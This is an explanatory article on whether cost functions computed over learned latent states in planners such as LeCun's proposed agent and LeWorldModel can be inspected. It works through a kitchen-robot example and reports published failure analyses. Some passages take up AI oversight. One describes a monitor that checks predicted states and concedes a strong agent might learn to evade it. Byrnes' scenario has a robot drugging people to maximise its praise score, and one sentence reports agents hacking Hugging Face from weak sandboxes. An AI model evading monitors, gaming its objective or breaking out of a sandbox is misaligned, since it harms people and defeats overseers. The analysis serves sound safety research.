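# Readable cost functions computed over learned latent representations

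## How a planner scores imagined futures, and what it means for a cost to be readable

Some artificial agents choose their actions by planning. They predict the outcomes of many possible courses of action, score each outcome with a formula, and carry out the course with the best score. Engineers call the formula a cost function when lower scores are better. It can be short enough for anyone to read in a few seconds. A household robot's cost function, for example, might add together penalties for heat, closeness to people and energy use. But in many recent designs the formula's inputs come from neural networks, which turn camera images into long lists of numbers that nobody chose or named. Researchers disagree about whether a person can usefully inspect such a cost function. Some consider the written formula an advantage over agents that have none, others reply that it hides the part that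 matters, and a third group is trying to make the inputs readable too.

### The planning loop

The best-known design comes from Yann LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It describes an agent with six modules: perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor, a short-term memory and a configurator. Most of what the paper describes did not yet exist when he wrote it.

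Planning starts with the encoder, a trained network that turns the current observation x (a camera image, say) into a vector s[0]. This vector, the latent state, stands for the state of the world in everything that follows. The actor proposes a sequence of actions a[0], a[1] and so on. A second trained network, the predictor, takes the latent state and the first action and forecasts the next latent state. It then takes its own forecast and the second action and forecasts the state after that, and so on to the end of the plan:

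s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

The encoder and predictor together make up the world model, although LeCun's own diagram puts the encoder in a separate perception module. This rollout contains no images. LeCun favours a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict representations instead of pixels so that it can drop unpredictable details, such as the ripples on a pond.

The cost module then gives each predicted state a number, C(s[t]), which LeCun calls its energy and glosses as the agent's "discomfort". The cost of the whole plan is the sum over its steps:

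F(x) = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor changes the plan to lower F, the predictor rolls out the new plan, and the two repeat this until F stops falling. Because every module is differentiable, the actor can compute how a small change to each action would affect F and follow that gradient, though LeCun allows other search methods where gradients work badly. The agent carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the result, and plans again.

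Control engineers have long used this procedure, which they call model-predictive control. LeCun writes that his version differs from the classical one in that "the world model and the cost function are learned". He also insists, in the same paper, that one part of the cost must never learn. These claims are consistent only because the cost module has a second part that does learn, and because even the fixed part takes learned vectors as its input.

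The agent also has a fast mode that skips the loop. A policy network, trained to copy the slow mode's plans, maps the latent state directly to an action. It does not evaluate the cost when choosing, so what a person learns from reading the cost applies to the fast mode only as far as the network copies those plans faithfully.

Working systems follow the slow loop with a much simpler cost. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a planner for a robot that starts from a picture of the desired outcome. The encoder turns the picture into a goal vector, and the cost of a plan is the L1 distance (the absolute differences, coordinate by coordinate, added up) between that vector and the predicted state at the plan's end. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper with LeCun among its authors, use the squared distance instead, over a latent state of 192 numbers:

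C(ẑ_H) = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

Here ẑ_H is the predicted latent state at the end of the plan and z_g is the encoded goal image. Both systems search with the cross-entropy method. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, scores them, keeps the few with the lowest cost, draws the next batch from around those, and repeats. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) describes a reproduction of LeWorldModel that draws 300 sequences per round, uses the best 30 to shape the next round, and runs for 30 rounds, so it scores 9,000 imagined futures for each plan. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) states that in such a search "nothing but the latent distance decides the ranking".

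### The cost module

LeCun's cost module has more parts than a distance to a goal. It begins with a sum of two:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, the hardwired part, which scores a state for immediate badness. TC is the critic, a trained part that estimates the intrinsic cost still to come. Each is in turn a weighted sum of terms:

IC(s) = u₁·IC₁(s) + u₂·IC₂(s) + … + u_k·IC_k(s)

TC(s) = v₁·TC₁(s) + v₂·TC₂(s) + … + v_l·TC_l(s)

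For a robot, LeCun suggests intrinsic terms for external force overloads, dangerous electrical, chemical or thermal surroundings, excessive power consumption and low energy reserves. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a plain-language account of the proposal, mentions damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. LeCun's list also includes very different terms, such as a drive to seek human company or a term that makes human pain unpleasant to the robot. A gauge could measure power draw, but recognising someone else's pain requires a trained detector, even in the present moment. LeCun's paper lists all these terms together without giving a formula for any of them.

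LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside modification can cause what he calls an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The proposal has kept the same basic structure since. Lecture slides by LeCun (2026) show a task objective and a guardrail objective that implements safety constraints. Both take the predicted sequence of state representations as input. In earlier slides, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are "controllable & safe" by design, which is a separate claim with its own arguments.

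The weights u and v come from the configurator, the module that sets up the rest of the agent for the task at hand. For the intrinsic cost, LeCun thinks the configurator should perhaps adjust only the weights, since more complex modulation could make the agent's basic drives, including its safety guardrails, hard to control. He also calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. Because the weights can change, anyone inspecting the cost needs the values that were in force when the agent planned. A guardrail term whose weight has dropped close to zero has almost no effect, even though it is still in the formula. The weights are easy to record because there are only a handful of them, but predicting them in a new situation would require understanding the configurator.

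### Two kinds of readability

A cost can be readable in two ways. It has formula readability if a person can read the expression and say what it does with its inputs. It has input readability if a person can say what each input stands for and check that this is correct. The LeWorldModel cost has full formula readability, since it only subtracts, squares and adds. It has very little input readability, because its 192 numbers got their values from training and nobody assigned them meanings.

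The second requirement also appears in earlier work on interpretable models. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several properties that researchers had all been calling interpretability. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Decomposability "requires that inputs themselves be individually interpretable", so a model with anonymous or highly engineered features is not decomposable, however simple its arithmetic. Lipton used this point to challenge the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

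Lipton wrote about supervised learning and set reinforcement learning aside, but his condition also applies well to a planner, since a weighted sum of terms is the kind of model he had in mind. One of his examples is the credit score. FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression, partly for interpretability, on inputs such as debt ratio and the number of late payments. An applicant can dispute a late payment. If FICO replaced those inputs with 192 unnamed coordinates, the calculation would be no harder to follow, but the applicant could no longer dispute any of the inputs.

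Later writers have kept the condition. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) restates it and adds the demanding requirement that a person be able to understand every part of a decomposable model without additional tools. A readout, which is a small function fitted on labelled data to extract a named quantity from a latent state, would presumably count as an additional tool. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's headings.

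A short formula does not guarantee simulatability either. The planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) starts from a raw cost that fits on one line, the mean squared difference between two arrays, each with 256 rows of 1,280 numbers. Computing one score by hand would take 327,680 subtractions, and the person doing them would not know what any of the differences represented.

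The cost is not decomposable, either alone or taken together with the encoder and predictor. On its own, it is a plain calculation on opaque inputs. The full system does have readable inputs, because it starts from camera images and anyone can look at an image. Lipton makes a related point in favour of deep networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. But the system uses millions of trained parameters to turn those images into a score. LeWorldModel, a small system, has 15 million.

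Lipton also warns that even when the inputs have names, the weights of a linear model can be hard to interpret, because they can change depending on which other inputs are included. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Someone who reads a weight on "heat" in a robot's cost likewise has to know what the other terms already cover.

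### Why even a battery term needs a prediction

Battery charge looks like the best case for input readability. The robot's meter gives the charge as a percentage, which a second meter could confirm. If a cost term applied only to the present moment, an engineer could connect the meter directly to it.

A planner has to score moments that have not happened yet. To compare two routes across a building, it needs the battery charge at the end of each. A meter can give at most the starting charge, so the predictor has to supply the final values. Every term in the sum F(x), which runs from s[1] to s[T], therefore depends on a learned component, even a term as simple as battery charge.

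LeCun proposes that the agent keep a separate model of itself, since the effects of its actions on its own body are easier to predict than the outside world. An engineer could also reserve one slot in the state vector for battery charge, feed the meter reading into it, and train the predictor to forecast that slot. The cost would then have a named input, and people could compare old forecasts with later meter readings. But they could do this only for futures that happened. In Singh's settings, the search scores 9,000 futures for one plan, and the robot experiences at most one of them. Judging whether the choice was right also requires knowing how the rejected futures would have turned out. The charge also depends on things outside the body, such as a slope or the weight of a load, which the world model must predict correctly first.

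How quickly the forecasts get worse depends on the system. Maes and colleagues note that prediction errors accumulate as the plan gets longer, and their planner limits this by executing only part of a plan before planning again. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) gives a mathematical bound on planning regret, meaning how much worse the chosen plan is than the best one available. For a plan of T steps, the bound is roughly T times the bound for a single step. This is an upper limit, and actual errors may be much smaller. Singh measured prediction errors in a toy navigation task, relative to the error of a forecast in which nothing moves. The predictor's error was 0.066 of that baseline at five environment steps ahead and 0.189 at seventy-five, where the forecast was still useful.

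### A robot with a hot pan

A made-up example shows what follows for someone who reads the cost. A kitchen robot has to bring a hot pan to the table. Its cost has three terms:

cost = 3 × hot + 3 × near-person + 0.1 × energy

"Hot" runs from 0 for a cold pan to 1 for a pan just off the flame. "Near-person" runs from 0 when nobody is nearby to 1 for contact. "Energy" is the number of units of charge used. The planner scores each plan at a single predicted state to keep the arithmetic short.

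In plan A, the robot cools the pan at the tap, then takes the short route to the table, passing close to someone. In plan B, it leaves the pan to cool on a ceramic hob, then takes the long route. The world model forecasts (0.1, 0.9, 4) for plan A and (0.1, 0.4, 6) for plan B. But the hob is still on, although it looks the same to the camera as a cold one, so the pan in plan B will be at full heat when the robot picks it up.

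| | hot | near-person | energy | cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, as predicted | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.3 + 2.7 + 0.4 = 3.4 |
| Plan B, as predicted | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6 | 0.3 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.1 |
| Plan B, with its true heat | 1.0 | 0.4 | 6 | 3.0 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 4.8 |

The search picks plan B, which has a computed cost of 2.1. Plan B's true cost is 4.8, and the search should have picked plan A. The second and third rows use the same formula, with the same terms and weights, and the arithmetic is correct in both. Nothing is wrong with the formula, so studying it would not reveal why the search chose the wrong plan.

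An inspector can use the formula to work out which inputs need the closest checking. Plan B's cost is 1.3 lower than plan A's, and the weight on heat is 3, so an error of more than about 0.43 in plan B's heat reverses the choice. An error in energy would have to exceed 13 units to do the same. Errors shared by both plans don't affect the ranking. If the pan were at full heat under both, A's cost would be 6.1 and B's 4.8, and the planner would still correctly choose B. But the inspector can't tell from the formula whether an error that reverses the choice has occurred.

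The same could happen with a broken thermometer, but everyone knows what a thermometer should measure and how to test one. The pan example understates the problem, because its inputs already have names and lack only a way to test them. A system like LeWorldModel doesn't even have a coordinate called "hot".

A fault of this general kind appears in LeWorldModel. Its planner relies on the assumption that a small latent distance to the goal image means a small real distance to the goal. Singh tested this assumption in TwoRoom, a simulated floor plan with a dividing wall and a door. For pairs of positions less than 20 units apart, latent and true distance correlated at 0.668. Beyond 40 units, the correlation within each band of distances was below 0.13. Past about 120 units, latent distance began to fall as true distance grew, so moving away from the goal could lower the cost. The planner reached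 26% of goals that were 100 steps away, and 26 of its 37 failed runs ended farther from the goal than they started.

The latent state contained the agent's position, which a linear readout recovered almost perfectly (an R² of 0.992, where 1 is perfect). When Singh replaced the cost with the distance between positions recovered this way, and retrained nothing else, success rose to 88%. With a learned estimate of the number of steps between two states, it rose to 98%. The weights released with the original work showed the same flattening, but the gains were smaller and the position readout did better than the learned estimate. Success rose from 14% to 70% with the readout and to 34% with the estimate. These results come from one independent researcher's preprint on one toy environment, with a single training run behind each set of weights. Singh does not claim to know why the latent space has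 this shape.

Two other papers report related problems. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that LeWorldModel's cost is a good guide only close to the goal, and that farther out it has false low points where the planner gets stuck. Using a different distance measure, again without retraining, improved success on all four tasks tested. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in object manipulation, where an object's position and orientation can be accurately decodable from the latent state yet barely affect the latent distance.

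Singh tested a squared distance, which is about as readable as a cost can be. Singh found the fault by taking 7,140 pairs of known positions, encoding a rendered image of each position, and comparing the latent distances with the true ones. This was possible because the simulator records the true positions.

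## The case that an explicit cost makes an agent easier to inspect

Singh could repair LeWorldModel's planner by replacing only the cost, because the cost was a separate expression. An agent whose goals are spread through the weights of a single network has no such part to replace. LeCun thinks keeping the cost separate makes an agent controllable. Others have argued that it makes the agent easier to inspect. These claims are different, because a cost that nobody can read could still make a robot behave safely, and a readable one could steer it into a crowd.

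### Safe by design

LeCun wants AI systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", a phrase from the slides for his 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*. He used it again in Paris in February 2025 and named large language models (LLMs) as the systems that depend on fine-tuning, according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. AMI Labs, the company he has since founded, promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan "subject to safety guardrails".

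An LLM writes text by predicting one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and its developers fine-tune it by training it further on examples or ratings of answers. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun sees a weakness in this method because people can ask an unlimited number of questions, but developers can train only for the common ones, and answers to the rest can be nonsense. A planner would compute its guardrail cost for every plan, even in a situation nobody trained it for, because it uses that cost to help pick an action. The cost could still be wrong in such a situation, since the encoder and predictor also learn from examples.

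The Harvard slides also contain a calculation. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

At e = 0.01, the formula gives 37% for 100 tokens and under 1% for 500. It assumes that each token carries the same independent risk and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Those assumptions now look too strong. According to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that AI can already prove mathematical theorems. Long proofs would rarely be correct if the model could not recover from mistakes. The formula would also be an argument against planners, because they chain predictions too.

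LeCun's case for guardrails does not need that formula. His slides apply a task cost to the final state of a plan and guardrail costs to the entire trajectory. In symbols, with D for the task cost and G for the guardrail cost:

F = D(s[T]) + G(s[1]) + G(s[2]) + … + G(s[T])

Suppose the kitchen robot's route has three steps, with "near-person" values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. A cost computed only from the last step would be 0.1, which would not reflect the robot passing close to a person at the second step. LeCun wants guardrails at every level when the robot plans at several levels of detail.

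AMI Labs' page uses the phrase "subject to", which in mathematics introduces a constraint, so it could mean something stricter than a cost term. Gains elsewhere can outweigh a weighted term but not a constraint. The robot prefers plan B when its detour uses 6 units of charge, but above 19 units the weighted sum would favour plan A and its close pass. A hard limit of 0.5 on "near-person" would rule out plan A however much energy plan B used. LeCun's slides describe a search that minimises the objectives, which suggests weighted terms. Anyone with the formula could see whether a given robot used a weighted term or a constraint.

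An auditor can also see how the planner handles uncertainty without understanding the networks. In LeCun's slides, the world model can produce a set of plausible futures for each plan, and the planner can compare plans by their average or worst-case cost. Suppose the world model gives a 10% chance that the hob is on. Plan B then costs 2.37 on average (0.9 × 2.1 + 0.1 × 4.8), less than plan A's 3.4, so the robot uses the hob. In the worst case plan B costs 4.8, so the robot goes to the tap. The choice between average and worst case makes no difference, though, if none of the world model's predicted futures has the hob on.

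The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) quotes LeCun asking in Seoul on the same day, 12 October 2026, how anyone can make sure that a system acts in ways that are "proper or safe" without the ability to predict consequences. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in April that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". These remarks support the view that prediction is necessary for safety. "Safe by design" is a much stronger claim, because it requires prediction and a written cost to be sufficient. LeCun is more cautious in 金融界, where he expects future systems to evaluate safety constraints before they act, but says that building this is not simple and considers it a problem that engineering can solve.

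LeCun also blames bad engineering for this year's accidents. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports his view that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July did what people had asked of them, inside badly designed sandboxes. If the agent were a planner, investigators could test such a claim by recomputing the scores of the plans it had considered, but a pure LLM leaves no such scores.

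### An explanation for every action

LeCun's remarks are mostly about control. The 2022 forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that interpretability "becomes much easier" in this architecture. The world model only predicts and a separate cost does the scoring, so every action the search produces has a causal explanation. As a comment below the post explains, the agent took the action because it predicted that the action would lead to a specific low-cost state.

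Suppose the robot in the hot pan example carries out plan B and scorches the table. The log shows that plan B won on a heat forecast of 0.1, so the robot chose the hob because its world model predicted that the pan would cool there. The pan was actually at full heat, so the fault was in the world model, not the cost function. An investigator can use the formula and the log to locate this fault afterwards, although the formula alone could not have revealed it beforehand.

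The log does not show whether the rejected plan would have gone better. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a November 2026 preprint on this problem by Randall Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku. Their example is a boat pushed off course by an unknown current, and the problem is to work out where it would have ended up on another heading in the same current. They prove that a world model trained only on what actually happened lacks the information to determine this, however much data it has. Their remedy combines the observed outcome with the model's predictions for the other actions. Under certain physical and mathematical conditions it requires no retraining, and in four physics simulators it raised the fit (R²) from 0.38–0.46 to 0.86–0.96. An investigator who wants to tell a bad decision from bad luck would need a method like this in addition to the log.

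The forum post also proposes that, before the agent acts, a monitor could use the predicted states to check that the plan "doesn't contain any catastrophic world states" and stop it if it does. The author concedes that a powerful enough agent might learn to model such checks and avoid them, but thinks the transparent structure gives the defender a big advantage.

None of this amounts to LeCun's larger claim, which the post's author does not share. The author expects most safety-relevant behaviour to emerge from the interaction of a strong world model with simple drives, so that nobody could tell from the design whether the agent would be dangerous. The author compares this with self-driving cars, which still need huge amounts of testing even though engineers can understand and debug each component. The author also cites a rule of thumb from computer systems that each extra nine of reliability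 (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) costs ten times as much. The comment that spells out the causal explanation also calls the architecture "definitely dangerous by default".

### Keeping the modules apart

The post's argument holds only if people can understand the world model's hidden states and training keeps the modules separate. The author thinks understanding the hidden states "seems doable" with Circuits, an approach in which researchers work out what small groups of neurons compute. If the modules don't stay separate, the author warns, the world model or the configurator could learn implicit policies that would steer the agent's behaviour in ways the cost does not show.

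The gradient of the cost could cause this. During planning, it changes only the actions. If training let it change the predictor's weights too, the predictor could lower the cost just by forecasting cool pans. Its forecasts would then partly reflect what scores well, and the causal explanation would be worth much less. LeCun's paper does not say that the whole agent trains end to end, and the post's author corrected the post when a reader pointed this out. But the configurator has to learn to adjust the other modules, so the author still expects a phase in which the modules adapt to one another.

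Existing planners meet this condition more easily because they have fewer parts. The abstract of the V-JEPA 2 paper, reprinted on Language Log, describes a robot world model trained on under 62 hours of unlabelled robot video. The training used no task-specific reward, so there was no task cost to bias the model's forecasts.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, is less hopeful about the first condition than about the second. In a comment on the forum post, he rephrases its optimism as the view that interpretability seems "extraordinarily hard if not impossible in this approach" and would be even harder in others. He is moderately optimistic that a world model can remain just a world model and a value function (the counterpart of LeCun's critic) just a value function, because designers can tailor each data structure and algorithm narrowly to its job. Another commenter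 replies that every module has to optimise something to do its job, so any of them might develop its own goals.

If Byrnes is right, knowing which data structure is the world model and which is the critic still gives a narrower advantage when nobody can read the vectors, because engineers can test each one separately. They can compare the world model's forecasts with the states that follow, and the critic's estimates with the intrinsic cost that later builds up.

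Suppose the robot won't drive past the sofa. Either the world model wrongly forecasts a collision or the critic assigns a high cost to a harmless state. An engineer can steer the robot past the sofa by hand, encode what the camera then sees, and give that state to the critic. A low cost would suggest that the forecast was wrong, and a high cost that the critic was. This test could miss a fault in the encoder, because the encoder produces the state being tested.

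### What the formula alone gives an auditor

An auditor who knows nothing about the networks can still learn a fair amount from the robot's cost:

cost = 3 × hot + 3 × near-person + 0.1 × energy

Because the list of terms is complete, the auditor can see what is missing from it. It has no term for water on the floor, so if a plan floods the kitchen while cooling the pan, the flood adds nothing to the plan's cost. Reading LeWorldModel's cost in the same way shows that it has no guardrail, and V-JEPA 2's planner has none either, so neither system can be used to test LeCun's guardrails.

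The weights determine how the terms trade off. Lowering "near-person" by 0.1 reduces the total cost by 0.3, so the robot will use up to 3 extra units of charge to do it. Anyone who thinks 3 units is too little can object before the robot moves.

The auditor can also check whether anyone has altered the expression by comparing it with the approved version. This matters for LeCun's proposal, which requires the guardrail terms to be immutable. Engineers can detect changed parameters in a neural network with a similar comparison, but they would not learn what the change does, whereas a weight in the expression that has gone from 3 to 0.3 needs little interpretation.

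Finally, the auditor can change a weight and run the search again. This takes a working copy of the agent, but no understanding of its vectors. For the two plans in the example, the scores come out as follows:

| Weights | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 3.4 | 2.1 | B |
| Near-person cut from 3 to 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.02 | A |
| Energy raised from 0.1 to 1 | 7.0 | 7.5 | A |
| Hot raised from 3 to 30 | 6.1 | 4.8 | B |

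As the last row shows, an auditor worried about burns could multiply the weight on heat by ten, and the robot would still leave the pan on the live hob. No weight on heat can change the choice, because the world model forecasts the same heat for both plans. The table also simplifies a real rerun, in which the planner would search again and might find a third plan. Since the cross-entropy method draws its candidates at random, the auditor would have to repeat the search or fix the random draws to be sure that the new weight had caused any change in plan.

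### Policy networks

A policy network, like the one in the fast mode of LeCun's agent, picks actions without searching or scoring alternatives. It may still have been trained on a written objective. Engineers often train such networks by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn reward more likely, and the reward function can be as short and plain as the robot's cost. Reading it would help an auditor.

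The reward function, though, only shapes the network during training. The robot doesn't evaluate it when acting, and the network may have learned any habit that happened to earn reward. If people always sat on the left side of the training kitchen, a network that had learned to keep right would have scored as well as one that had learned to avoid people. An auditor could tell the two apart by seating someone on the right and watching the robot. The planner, by contrast, uses the written cost to rank plans when it chooses between them. Changing a trade-off is also harder in a policy network because it usually requires retraining, which may also change other behaviour.

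For the same reason, a commenter on the forum post concedes that the planner's world states may be hard to decode, but expects this to be much easier than working out what an agent is trying to do from a policy network's activations. No experiment supports the comparison.

LeCun and Manyika discuss LLM systems in which the LLM produces many candidate answers and a second neural network rates them and picks the best. An auditor can test or replace this scorer separately, but has no formula to read. LeCun's critic is also a scorer of this kind.

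### From vectors to catastrophes

The post offers no proof that people will be able to understand the hidden states. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of LeCun, calls LeCun's world model "just another opaque, uninterpretable neural network" in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, and one reply to the post describes the agent as a "pile of vectors". Researchers have tools for decoding latent states, but the argument holds only if those tools work on the states that matter. If they don't, the explanation of plan B would be that the robot chose the hob because it predicted a list of 192 numbers that scored 2.1.

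To check a plan for catastrophes, the monitor would need both an explanation and a function that takes in such a list and determines whether someone gets burned. LeCun's guardrail terms would need the same function, but neither he nor the post's author supplies one.

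## The case that a readable formula can hide unreadable inputs

Algon, a commenter on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, questioned whether the design makes interpretability any easier. Algon described the agent as still "a big old pile of vectors generated by SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network), with a cost function attached "that we can use to calculate stuff". People could do the calculation without understanding what it means in the model's terms. Algon said researchers might use Circuits methods to find recognisable concepts in the vectors, but added that the same is true of any neural network today.

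Algon also doubts that anyone can write the guardrail terms. Terms about the agent's own internals could not make it safe without crippling it. Terms about people would require finding the representation of people in a world model that may be "a shifting inscrutable mess".

### Five ratings and one network

LeCun left his social drives, such as enjoying human company, without a formula. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, guesses at one and invites LeCun to correct him. Engineers film what the robot sees while it does whatever it likes, flailing about at random for instance. They then pay people to rate the video frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are feeling joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it,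 and whether someone is in pain. A weighted average combines the ratings:

score = w₁·interaction + w₂·joy + w₃·company + w₄·praise − w₅·pain

The engineers train a network to produce this score from any frame, freeze its weights and install it in the intrinsic cost, where a high score lowers the cost. Byrnes calls this network the Prosociality Score Model.

He then imagines that the robot straps people into beds and puts them on morphine and heroin drips until they praise it deliriously. He gives no weights, but if each is 0.2, a family dinner rated 8, 6, 10, 1 and 1 scores 4.8. The drugged patients get four tens and the lowest rating for pain, so they score 7.8, the highest the formula allows.

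Someone who read the five questions could have foreseen this, because none of them asks whether the people agreed to any of it. The example so far supports readable formulas, but the robot never computes the weighted average. That five-term formula stays in the engineers' records, and the robot's cost has a single term, the output of a trained network. An auditor who thinks praise counts for too much therefore has no weight to lower. The engineers could instead train one network for each question and put the weighted average in the cost. That would restore the weights, but each input would still be a network's output, named by a person.

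Byrnes's main worry is how the frozen network and the critic would generalise to unfamiliar scenes. A commenter pointed out that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design takes latent states as input, not video frames. Byrnes replied that this might ease one of his generalisation problems but could make the labelling much harder, because the latent variables would include "inscrutable information" about how the AI conceives of the scene. For example, a person might feel physically well but be in mental distress. Byrnes would want the cost to be low when the AI is considering the person's physical comfort and high when it is considering the distress, so a human rater would have to tell these two states apart.

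The severity of this problem depends on the encoder. In LeWorldModel, an image always produces the same vector, so engineers can attach the image's label to that vector. In LeCun's proposal, the configurator primes the perception module to extract whatever matters for the current task. A robot fetching a blanket and a robot comforting the person under it could therefore encode the same picture differently, and a label that fits one vector might not fit the other. Predicted states are hard to label in both designs because there is no picture to show a rater. Byrnes was also puzzled about how an immutable cost could keep using latent variables that change as the encoder learns.

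One commenter suggested training more networks to translate latent states into text, so that people could read the states without understanding the networks that produced them. The commenter did not know how to train these translators alongside the critic, but thought the problem was solvable. Another proposed a simple classifier to map a video model's internal vectors to human feelings. Byrnes accepted this as standard practice and said the hard problems were elsewhere. Both suggestions add another learned component between the vector and the word a person reads.

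Byrnes still sees value in separate modules, even if each is "a big mess of a trillion uninterpretable floating-point numbers". The commenter he was answering replied that values and planning could leak into the world model unless designers prevent it, and advised looking at the architecture and training methods instead of the labels.

### Moving the objective into the encoder

A short construction shows how far such a leak could go. Take any planner with latent states s, a predictor Pred and a cost J. The cost can be as complicated as you like, say a network with a billion parameters. Now rewrite the planner so that its encoder computes s as before and then puts the cost in front of it:

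s′ = (J(s), s)

The rewritten predictor ignores that first number, forecasts the rest as before, and computes a new first number from the forecast:

Pred′((j, s), a) = (J(Pred(s, a)), Pred(s, a))

The rewritten cost function is then

C′(s′) = the first coordinate of s′

Both planners predict the same states for any sequence of actions and assign them the same costs, so they choose the same actions when they use the same search and random draws. The original cost function needed a billion parameters, while the new one only picks out a number. A short formula therefore doesn't limit the combined complexity of the formula and the networks.

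In the kitchen, the robot's cost would shrink from three terms to "cost = s₁". An auditor could no longer list the terms to see what was missing, or read how much charge the robot would use to stay clear of someone. Comparing the formula with the approved version would not reveal a change inside the encoder. Changing the weight on s₁ would not help either, because multiplying it by ten turns the scores of plans A and B from 3.4 and 2.1 into 34 and 21, and the robot still chooses plan B.

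A milder version works without an extra coordinate. Let g be any invertible change of the latent space, such as a rotation or a stretch. Suppose the encoder applies g to every state, the predictor undoes g, makes its forecast and reapplies g, and the cost undoes g before scoring. The planner then behaves exactly as before, although every number in its latent states may have changed and the cost may look very different.

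This lets weights disappear from view. Suppose a cost penalises errors in two coordinates:

cost = 4·(Δx)² + (Δy)²

If the encoder doubles x, the same cost becomes an unweighted squared distance. Suppose plan P ends 3 units from the goal in x, and plan Q ends 5 units away in y. With x doubled, P costs 36 and Q costs 25, so the planner chooses Q. With the original coordinates, the same formula gives 9 and 25, so the planner chooses P, and someone who had only the formula would see no difference between the two cases.

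Some formulas can hide less in their inputs than others. A plain distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture that pushing a cup off a table is easier than getting it back. Bai and Xiong (2026) make this general point in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA* about LeWorldModel's cost, which is the same from A to B as from B to A. A cost defined as the first coordinate does not have this limit.

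Existing planners that use the same cost formula can differ widely in how well that cost reflects the task. Hu and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with DINO-WM, which plans using image features from a separately trained network. Both use squared latent distance as their cost. For pairs of images, they checked whether a larger latent distance went with a larger difference in the variables that matter for the task, such as an object's position. On the manipulation task Push-T, the rank correlation was 0.13 for LeWorldModel and 0.70 for DINO-WM. On Cube, another manipulation task, it was 0.00 and 0.46. In a maze, the two were about equal.

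A higher correlation did not guarantee better planning. With one of the search methods, DINO-WM succeeded in 51.7% of Push-T runs and LeWorldModel in 63.9%. DINO-WM's forecasts on that task had about eight times the relative error of LeWorldModel's. But an auditor who had checked what squared distance meant in one of these systems would still have to check it in the other.

### An encoder trained without the cost

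The best reply to the construction is that ordinary self-supervised training would not produce such an encoder. LeWorldModel's training has one part that penalises errors in predicting the next latent state and another, SIGReg, that pushes the vectors towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction, so that the encoder cannot make prediction trivial by giving every image the same vector. Neither part involves a cost for heat or closeness to people, so one coordinate of the trained encoder would equal a particular complicated cost only by coincidence.

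If the designers fix the encoder before anyone chooses an objective, the formula must contain everything specific to that objective. Anyone who has the encoder can then reconstruct the whole objective from the formula, so a short formula does mean a simple objective, relative to that encoder. But a person reading the formula may still be unable to tell what the objective means, because the encoder's coordinates have no names.

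An encoder with nothing hidden in it can also give a plain formula a misleading meaning. Hu and colleagues prove an extreme case of the mismatch they found between what a readout can recover and what latent distance reflects. In their construction, d_q of the d_z latent coordinates hold the task variables, scaled by a factor α, and the rest are independent noise. The correlation between squared latent distances and squared task distances is

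ρ = (1 + (d_z − d_q) / (α⁴·d_q))^(−1/2)

LeWorldModel's latent space has 192 coordinates, and in a simple example three of them would hold the task variables. If every coordinate has the same spread (α = 1), the correlation is only 0.125, because the other 189 outweigh those three. If the three have a tenth of the others' spread (α = 0.1), the correlation falls to about 0.001. The readout still works perfectly, since it can multiply the small coordinates by ten. A trained latent space may not separate the task variables this neatly, but SIGReg pushes towards equal spread, so some dilution could happen unintentionally.

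LeCun's own proposal may let the cost shape the encoder. He writes that the gradient of the cost can pass back through the world model, the actor and perception "for planning, reasoning, and learning". The 2022 forum post treats a similar remark about the architecture diagram as a sign that the world model might not train purely by self-supervision. The diagram alone doesn't establish this, since planning can use the same gradients with every weight fixed. But LeCun also lists "learning", which leaves open the possibility that the cost shapes perception, and the configurator adjusts perception for the goal in any case. Anyone relying on the reply would need an explicit rule that the cost's gradient never changes the encoder's weights.

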